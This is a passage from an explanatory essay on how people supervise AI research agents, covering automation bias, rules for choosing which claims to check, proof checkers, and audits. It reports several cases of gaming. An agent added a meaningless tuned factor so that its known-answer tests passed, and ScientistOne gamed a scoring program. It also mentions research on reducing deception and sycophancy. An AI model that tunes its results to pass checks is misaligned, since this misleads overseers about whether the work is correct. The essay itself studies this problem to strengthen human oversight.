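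where μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, *f* is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ² terms depend on how far matter has moved. The limiting cases are easy to work out. Across the line of sight the strength is σ_v², and along it (1 + *f*)²σ_v². At the distance used in the tests *f* is roughly 0.7, so the blurring is almost three times as strong in one direction as in the other. The agent's program used the same strength in every direction.

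For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients within this design. Each change improved one curve and made another worse, and errors in the six affected curves ranged from 8% to 86%. The physicist suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong, but the agent defended it and carried on. The agent rebuilt the program only after the physicist named the directional blurring. The rebuild took one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the same pattern in machine-learning projects, where agents made small changes to failing approaches instead of starting again with new ones.

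Two of the nine output curves were still slightly off. The agent multiplied one term by a number, α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the reference. Every known-answer test passed. But α had no meaning, since it appears nowhere in CLASS-PT and no derivation produces it. Like the 6 in *y* = 6*x*, its value was chosen only to make the output match the known answers.

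The project's written rules forbade "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as an ordinary free parameter in an existing formula. When the physicist asked what α stood for in the theory, the agent admitted that it had no derivation. Setting α to 0 pushed other errors above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that one part of the program still used the same blurring in every direction. Correcting it took three lines of code and no tuned numbers, and α was removed within an hour.

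Nguyen recommends three practices, and the record shows the limits of each:

- **Testing with several sets of cosmological parameters.** This should expose a number tuned to one set. But such tests were in place from the start, and they weren't what caught α.
- **Keeping a shared log of what earlier sessions had tried.** The log stopped the agent from solving the same problem twice. It didn't prevent the 33 wasted sessions, because each of them tried something new. Nguyen suggests calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have exposed the problem around session 30 instead of session 56.
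- **Forbidding corrections without a physical meaning.** The rule worked only once the physicist applied it. A program could do part of the job by setting each tuned number to an extreme value and repeating the tests.

Nguyen concludes that supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but a single project without a comparison can't establish that. The physicist also intervened only when the agent was stuck, so the record has no case where the physicist was wrong and the agent was right.

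### Newer models and other fields

Both projects involved one supervisor and models that are now old. More recent projects suggest that slips in algebra and code have become rarer, while wrong assumptions remain common.

Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, used newer Claude models, Opus and Fable, for three calculations about the strong nuclear force. The models made very few of the typing and algebra mistakes that people make. Most errors arose where the instructions left something open, such as whether to work in four dimensions or in the variable number that physicists use to control infinities. Lundstrum broke the work into small blocks, tested each one, then checked the whole. One overall check was that part of the answer must not depend on an arbitrary choice called the gauge. Each of the four overall checks on the first calculation exposed a problem. After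 the repairs, the results agreed on the first comparison with those of a collaborator who had worked without Claude.

In the second calculation, the correct result could grow no faster than the square of the charm quark's mass. Claude's result grew faster because it had written the mass in two different ways. The third calculation reused the instructions from the first and took only a few hours. Few other fields offer so many checks like the growth limit, so an agent's errors may be harder to find in, say, ecology.

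Experts in other subjects have caught similar mistakes. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who modelled thermonuclear burning with GPT-5 and had to reject rough approximations that the model had silently substituted for full solutions. In a project on complexity theory, an expert corrected a false assumption in a proof by Gemini 3 Pro. *Collider-Bench* (2026) reports that an expert's main contribution to reproducing particle-physics analyses was judgement about conventions, normalisation and which discrepancies matter.

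The widest collection, *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), contains 248 corrections that senior researchers made to agents' plans in 26 projects. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems. The agent proposed switching to a larger model because, according to a note in the project's files, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. The researcher kept the small model, and an audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text. In another project, an agent was fitting a cloth simulation with four of its six parameters fixed at zero. The agent had chosen these values earlier and repeated them in every run without testing them.

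Agents can also catch the specialist's mistakes. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had one scientist direct a team of Claude agents through three experiments on films of tiny crystals. An audit then traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant.

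The scientist was good at spotting outputs that made no physical sense. In one case, a lead agent had confirmed that the X-ray beam could move in steps of 0.01 mm, but a plot showed that all the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. The setting was correct, but the code didn't use it. The scientist also noticed that the agents had assigned directions to crystals where the data contained no peak. The agents, in turn, caught a value from the scientist that was wrong by a factor of ten, a wrong data folder and an inaccurate detector distance.

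A specialist can't rely on an agent to ask for help. Emami and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking its user questions, and it used the tool once in ten research tasks. When they required it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. But the replies were automatic instructions to continue, so the test shows the harm from interruptions without any benefit that real answers might have brought.

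### People who accept wrong advice

A specialist who spots an impossible number has to trust her own judgement over the agent's. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and measure the effect.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

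Physicians who received error-free model recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases in the second group had bad advice, so the average loss on those cases was about 28 points if the others were unaffected. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without a model.

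Experience offers some protection against accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
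|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a laboratory that judged its reviewers on routine work would hardly see the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

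Other results look more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing an image-reading model's advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The rate is low largely because the model was wrong only 120 times. In 12 of those 120 observations, or 10%, pathologists adopted the model's error to harmful effect. That is still far better than the radiologists did, perhaps because the pathologists could check the advice against the tissue themselves.

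*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to confirm independently. If this holds in research, scientists are most likely to accept an agent's claims without checking them in long derivations and large analyses, where an error would do them the most harm. The trials don't settle whether it holds, because they used short cases with known answers. A scientist has more time than a physician in a trial, but also has far more to check.

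### How often experts disagree

A second specialist may not agree with the first. Sun and colleagues gave researchers new to each project the files from before the correction and two plans, the agent's and one based on the correction by the project's senior researcher. The newcomers chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, so they disagreed with the senior researcher in about one decision in four. The best model chose it 63.5% of the time. In the *TASTE* benchmark of research proposals, human agreement was similar, at an estimated 77%.

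The newcomers weren't necessarily wrong in the other cases. The corrected plans were reconstructed from each project's full history, and nobody ran both plans to see which worked better. Sun and colleagues also kept only cases where models' answers varied, so these decisions may have been harder than usual.

Asking more people should help if their judgements are independent. If three researchers each choose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, a majority of them would choose it in about 83% of cases. But researchers with the same training may make the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

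Some disagreements come from how the question is worded. In the X-ray project, two people labelled the same 60 messages by purpose, for example as an idea or a finding. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower, between 0.22 and 0.38, on whether a message involved interpretation. Two AI models given the same task applied that label to any message with some interpretation, as the instructions specified, whereas the people tended to apply it only when interpretation made up most of the message. It is better to ask a specialist whether the manganese effect remains when both discarded wells are included than whether the result is "convincing", because two microbiologists might agree on the first question but disagree on the second.

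### Volume and fatigue

Agents write far more than anyone can read carefully. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text and the agents wrote the rest. Schwartz had 110 drafts of one paper. The senior researchers in Sun and colleagues' projects looked at each project several times a day, mainly to find work that had stalled or gone in the wrong direction.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency (relying on an automatic system without watching it closely) from automation bias (adopting its advice without checking it), and attributed both to limited attention. The same explanation fits the tired code reviewers described in "Before the run".

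Good agents make it harder for a reviewer to notice that she has stopped checking. If one result in 50 contains a serious error, she can approve everything and still be right 98% of the time. By the time anyone finds an error she missed, she may have approved hundreds more results.

### Strengthening the human check

A simple precaution is to write down an expected result before opening the agent's report. In the manganese experiment, the microbiologist might look up the strain and write "about 0.80 per hour without manganese, and a change of less than 5% with it". When the report gives 0.50 and 12%, both numbers stand out. The low rate could prompt her to check the incubator's temperature, which is the real problem. If she had opened the report first, 0.50 might have seemed reasonable.

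Medical studies show that a model can still mislead people who commit to their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

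When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's sources seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians judged whether a source supported the model's answer, so some may have seen support because they already found that answer persuasive. All of them committed to their own answer before seeing the model's, so the study can't show how much committing first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second one, so the order may matter less than one would expect.

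Lundstrum used a more demanding version of the same idea, working out several steps by hand and then requiring the agent's code to reproduce them. An even stronger check is for someone who hasn't seen the agent's answer to do the full calculation, as his collaborator did. This takes as long as doing the work without an agent, so it makes sense only for the results that everything else depends on.

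Warnings can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested them on 72 physicians, who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on three other models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings. The errors were also easy for the traffic light to catch, because people had inserted them and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. The light would probably stay green for a mistake like the missing terms in Schwartz's calculation.

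By contrast, explanations are a weak defence. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation didn't remove the harm.

For long projects, an AI assistant can search the records for the specialist. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built "audit agents" that answer a scientist's questions about a research run, trace claims to their evidence and repeat analyses. Scientists working with them found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The ratio could be large because the scientists working by hand found very few errors. They also had only the paper and code, so part of the gain may come from access to the full records. In addition, the team was testing its own product. Still, specialists will probably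 ask about the source of a number more often if they can get an answer in a minute.

The assistant's answers also need checking, and plots help because people can read them quickly. Many of the errors that the scientist caught in the X-ray experiments were visible in a plot. But a plot made by an agent can be misleading, as Claude's smoothed uncertainty band was, so a program that the agent can't change should draw the plot from the raw data.

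A laboratory can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It plants known errors in the reports, such as a rate in the wrong units or a correction with no meaning, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes any they missed before anyone uses the results. This gives reviewers feedback they don't get from checking a mostly reliable agent. A handful of errors is too few for a useful estimate, because a reviewer who catches six out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

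## How much human checking to keep as agents take over routine work

If the manganese report contains 100 claims and each takes ten minutes to check, the microbiologist needs almost 17 hours to check them all. The agent can produce another report in two days, so she'll soon fall behind unless she leaves some claims unchecked.

### Which claims to check by hand

Checking a claim by hand is worthwhile when

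$$p \times C > k$$

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *C* is the cost of the error if nobody catches it, and *k* is the cost of the check. Both costs have to be in the same unit, such as hours.

The agent could be wrong that the bacterium grows best at 37 °C. About 13% of the most accurate model's answers on AA-Omniscience were wrong, so 0.13 is a reasonable guess for *p*, the probability of a mistake. If a mistake would waste three weeks of laboratory work, or 120 hours, the expected loss is 0.13 × 120 = 15.6 hours, while looking up the temperature takes ten minutes.

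| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Check by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species grows best at 37 °C | 13% | 120 hours | 15.6 hours | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Both discarded wells were contaminated | 10% | 40 hours | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Yes |
| A background paper supports a sentence in the introduction | 20% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
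| An axis label is correct | 5% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds | 1 minute | No |

The 20% is close to the error rate that outside scientists found in Kosmos's statements about the literature. The other figures below the first row are guesses, but the decision often doesn't depend on them. The temperature is worth looking up if the chance of error is above *k*/*C* (10 minutes divided by 7,200, or one in 720), and no current model has an error rate that low on obscure facts.

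A claim may need a quick check but not a slow one. Reading a paper cited only as background may not be worth ten minutes, but confirming that it exists takes seconds, and an invented reference could lead to a one-year ban from arXiv.

The rule assumes that the check always works. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors prevents only half of the expected loss. The rule also gives the wrong answer if *C* leaves out other people's losses. A laboratory that publishes a false 12% may spend a day writing a correction, while another laboratory spends months building on the result.

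### How many claims to sample

The claims that fail this test still need an occasional look, because the guessed error rate may be too low. A random sample can reveal that. If a fraction *p* of the claims are false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the reviewer needs to bring this down to 5%, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

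| Share of claims that are false | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers. The formula assumes a long list of claims. In a report with 100 claims, five of them false, 45 checks are enough, because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice. The formula also assumes she recognises every false claim she checks. If she catches only half, she finds errors in 2.5% of claims when the true rate is 5%, and she needs to check 119 claims instead of 59.

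Checking a sample can reveal that a list contains errors without finding all of them. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, a sample of 59 will contain about three false claims on average, leaving about 47 in the rest of the list. An error in the sample is therefore a reason to look for others of the same kind. For example, if one quoted figure has the wrong unit, the reviewer should check the units of every quoted figure.

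### Claims that many others depend on

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, regardless of how many other claims depend on it. Suppose that only one of 100 claims is false, the incubation temperature, and that 60 others depend on it. A reviewer who samples 14 claims has a 14% chance of checking the temperature. If the sample misses it, the reviewer will probably check about eight or nine of the dependent claims, and each will look correct.

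The reviewer should therefore start with the claims that the most other work depends on, before taking any sample. She can find them by asking how much work someone would have to redo if each claim were false. If the claim about the temperature were false, someone would have to redo everything after the plan, whereas a mistake in a plot's colour scheme would affect only that plot. The wrong formula in Schwartz's physics project and the uniform blurring in CLAX-PT would both have ranked near the top by this measure.

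A program can count how many later results depend on a claim if the agent records which earlier results it used at each step. But the most important claims may be missing from that record. For example, an agent may assume a temperature of 37 °C without ever writing it down as a claim. The approved plan is a better place to look for such assumptions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Results are much harder to check in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where verifying a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. People can stop checking the steps of a result if a program can check every one of them.

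In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, and the refutation proves that a faster method exists. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), for which a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

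Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose the formal definition of running time counted every arithmetic operation as one step, however long the numbers. A program could then pack a huge set of candidate solutions into one number and test them together. Lean would accept a proof that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, although no real computer could run that algorithm quickly. A person therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They should also check the proof's assumptions, which Lean can list.

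A correct proof can also create new checking work. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so researchers now have to find out which of them still hold.

OpenAI released another computer-checked proof on the same day. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. To accept it as a proof about that theory, people had to be satisfied that the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. They also had to be careful about the scope of the result, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. According to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open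 in late November.

The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. No proof checker could have found this fault, because missing references don't affect whether a proof is valid.

### Targets that a program can measure

In many experiments a program can measure success even though it can't prove anything. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small openly available models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced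 researchers.

With targets like these, an agent can try many methods and discard the ones that score badly, so nobody has to judge each idea in advance. People still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Suppose a test for sycophancy counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score, but it would also ignore users who were right. A second test, in which the user offers a valid correction, would reveal this problem.

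The more an agent searches, the more such gaps matter. ScientistOne gamed one scoring program far more often when it had a larger search budget. People should therefore check the scoring program before the search starts and the winning solution afterwards. The hundreds of losing solutions need little attention, as long as the report gives their number.

The alignment result also provides little evidence about problems without an agreed measure, as the phrase "well-characterized" in its title makes clear. When models judged safety proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark, even the best did little better than guessing.

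### Claims without a reliable test

Most research claims have neither a proof checker nor a trusted score. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what outsiders would need in order to check the claims of AI research systems, mostly in machine learning. They screened 125 candidate papers and studied 24 working systems in detail, 22 of them from the era of language models.

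| What the system's developers disclose | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts, the written instructions to the model | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Any method of checking that a finding is new | 9 of 24 | 38% |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that others can repeat them. Without seeds or traces, a reviewer can run the code but may not be able to reproduce the original run or find out how many attempts came before it. Even the 83% may be too high, because Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code works.

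Ding and colleagues also found that nine of the 24 systems work in a closed loop, using one result to choose the next experiment. In seven of these, the choice depends on the system's own score or another internal measure. For an eighth, the published material doesn't show how the feedback works. The ninth, CAMEO, chooses its next test using measurements of real materials, but it dates from 2020, before language-model agents. No system from the language-model era was shown to have a loop guided by an outside test.

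That result depends on a strict definition. Ding and colleagues excluded a system called ChatBattery, even though its final candidate was made and tested in a laboratory, because the test came at the end and didn't guide the search. A test at the end may be enough for someone judging the final candidate, but a test during the search can stop the system from spending weeks on a false lead.

The counts also depend on one person's reading of each paper. A second person independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released materials, but on only 60% each for result selection and novelty checks, and 50% for autonomy. The second reader saw only abstracts, which often leave out such details, so these figures may overstate the problem. Still, the figures for code and seeds are much more reliable than the finding about closed loops, which depends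 on the autonomy ratings.

The search for papers ended in June 2026 and focused on computing. Google's molecule-designing agents, which used a robot's measurements to plan each round, seem to be a counterexample from outside the sample. The finding is best read as a description of 22 published systems, most of which had no laboratory for testing ideas.

### Where scientists now spend their time

Writing code and text has become faster, but surveys suggest that checking now takes up part of the time saved. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom and found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only researchers who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists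 may be lower.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, enough to check about ten claims by the estimate at the start of this section.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Another 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. More ideas don't help a laboratory that has no equipment available to test them, and a larger backlog makes it more important to discard bad ideas before running physical experiments. These figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted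 frequent AI users.

In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a research version of ChatGPT. The scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This roughly matches the rule *p* × *C* > *k*, since errors are probably more likely and more serious in such requests.

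However, a follow-up message is only a rough measure of checking. A scientist who looks up a source in a library leaves no message, while one who asks the model to check its own answer does, although that check is much weaker. OpenAI also asked 251 of the scientists for their views. In a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) writes that about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the model's value. 许 also reports two criticisms of the study, that its participants were already interested in AI and that nobody verified the software's classification of the messages.

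The most detailed evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

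| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more checking in total after the change, even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. If the shares apply to those same periods, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

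Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by fixes than by new features. This may mean that much of the lost human review had been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are more cautious because these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. They regard the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline.

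The comparison with experiments also has limits. A faulty change to a program often causes a visible failure, and a developer can reverse it in minutes. A wrong growth temperature in an experiment doesn't cause a crash. The result is therefore a stronger reason to reduce human checking of an agent's routine code, such as scripts that rename files, than of scientific conclusions.

AI companies have gone further in their own research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that, by Anthropic's definition, the model completes most of the task while a person supervises, corrects and approves it, but the person need not understand the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how often people intervene in their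 agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues consider these the closest available measure of human understanding, but still a poor one, because a person may step in after reading the code or only after seeing it fail. A falling rate of intervention could mean that the agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them.

### Delegation, responsibility and loss of skill

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work to agents, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

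They also worried about details that a correct final answer wouldn't reveal, such as which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. For a scientist working with human participants, an agent that reads confidential records without permission has done something wrong even if it produces the right average. The rule at the start of this section covers such cases only if the laboratory counts a breach of privacy as a harm.

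Seventeen interviews can show what concerns some scientists have, but not how common these concerns are. The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. Some were excited about faster progress, and others feared for the role of human scientists.

Ai2 holds that scientists who delegate a task to an agent remain responsible for how the agent does it. ArXiv similarly holds all co-authors responsible for an invented reference. Sharing responsibility across a team can result in nobody checking. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, writing in *The Hastings Center Report*, suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee AI-assisted contributions and take responsibility for their integrity.

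There is some evidence that naming a guarantor could change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. But a guarantor also needs time, access to the trace and the authority to stop a run. Without these, someone who signs 50 reports a week takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

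Human checking could weaken in the longer term if researchers lose their skills. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which some developers used AI while learning a new software library. The AI users understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average.

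These people were learning something new, so the result may not apply to a specialist with 20 years of experience, but it matters for whoever replaces her. A microbiologist who has never fitted a growth curve herself is less likely to notice that 0.50 per hour is too slow. A laboratory can guard against this by having trainees do some analyses themselves before they see the agent's version, which also provides an independent check on those analyses.

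### Three views on how to supervise agents

One view is that specialists remain essential however good the agents become. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, argue that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review and can't fully judge whether a result is important or valid in its context. But the volume of work agents produce makes it difficult for specialists to check. FARS, a system that does research without human help, wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours.

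Pal and Mueller propose charts that show recurring weaknesses across many papers and help people choose which ones to read. They tried the charts on 103 of the FARS papers. Weak comparisons with earlier methods, missing related work and poor statistical testing were more common in the papers with low scores. But the scores came from an AI reviewer, and about three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, which is too close together to help much in choosing. A paper with a convincing false claim might also score well and never reach a specialist. It would be better to choose papers for human checking by how serious the consequences would be if their claims were wrong.

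Others expect built-in evidence chains to replace much of this checking. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) promises that every output of its research software includes a history of how it was made. Zitnik describes scientists choosing the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. ScientistOne's good results in the audit of 75 papers are the best evidence for this approach so far.

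Evidence chains work well for numbers, references and accounts of what an agent did, because a program can trace each one to its origin. They are much weaker for conclusions. A perfect chain could connect the 12% to the raw readings of a plate that was too warm, and to a database entry that gives the wrong temperature. Somebody who became suspicious could still follow the chain to that entry in a minute. Chains make checking less work, which lowers *k* and makes more claims worth checking.

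Bodkin and colleagues take a third view, that the design of supervision matters more than its amount. They argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, however many approvals there are. They propose comprehension audits for AI companies, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. Between them, these people must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out, and must know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when nobody in the field can. If they fail, work on that project stops until they can explain it, and after repeated failures the whole team can lose its right to release anything.

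In the manganese project, an auditor might ask why the plate was at 37 °C. A microbiologist who could only answer that the agent had chosen it would fail the audit, and the auditor would find the project's most serious error within a minute. This kind of questioning also suits random sampling, because people who may be asked about any part of their work have a reason to understand all of it.

Bodkin and colleagues have only proposed these audits and don't report a trial showing that they reduce errors. Understanding a result also doesn't guarantee that it is right. Schwartz understood his physics calculation better than almost anyone could have, but at first he still missed that the formula was wrong. The small comparison of review schedules for AutoResearchClaw weakly supports the proposal, since a few well-placed reviews did better than a review at every stage.

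Each of these views suits different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Evidence chains can do most of the tracing of numbers and references. Specialists are hardest to replace where a claim depends on an assumption that the record doesn't contain. Audits test whether the specialists are still doing their share of the checking. The views differ mainly on what to do when there are too few specialists. Supporters of evidence chains would let the agents continue and rely on the records, while Bodkin and colleagues would stop the work until people caught up. Continuing seems reasonable for a reversible analysis of existing data, but not for an experiment that uses up the only sample.

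### When to stop checking

A laboratory can reduce its checking step by step, using the results of its own checks. It starts by checking every claim of a certain kind and counting the errors. After 59 claims in a row without an error, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If an error of that kind wastes half an hour, the expected time lost is then at most a minute and a half per claim. If a check takes two minutes, the laboratory can stop checking every claim and check only an occasional sample.

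By the same calculation, it is worth continuing to spend ten minutes looking up the growth temperature unless the error rate is below one in 720. Looking up such facts is simpler than establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence, which would require the laboratory to check more than 2,100 of them without finding an error.

A reviewer who finds no errors may also have missed some. If tests with planted errors show that a reviewer catches 60% of them, then finding no errors in 59 claims puts the upper bound on the true error rate at about 8%, not 5%. The laboratory should restart the count when it changes the model, the tools or the type of experiment. A record on soil bacteria at 30 °C is little help in predicting how the agent will handle a species it has never encountered.
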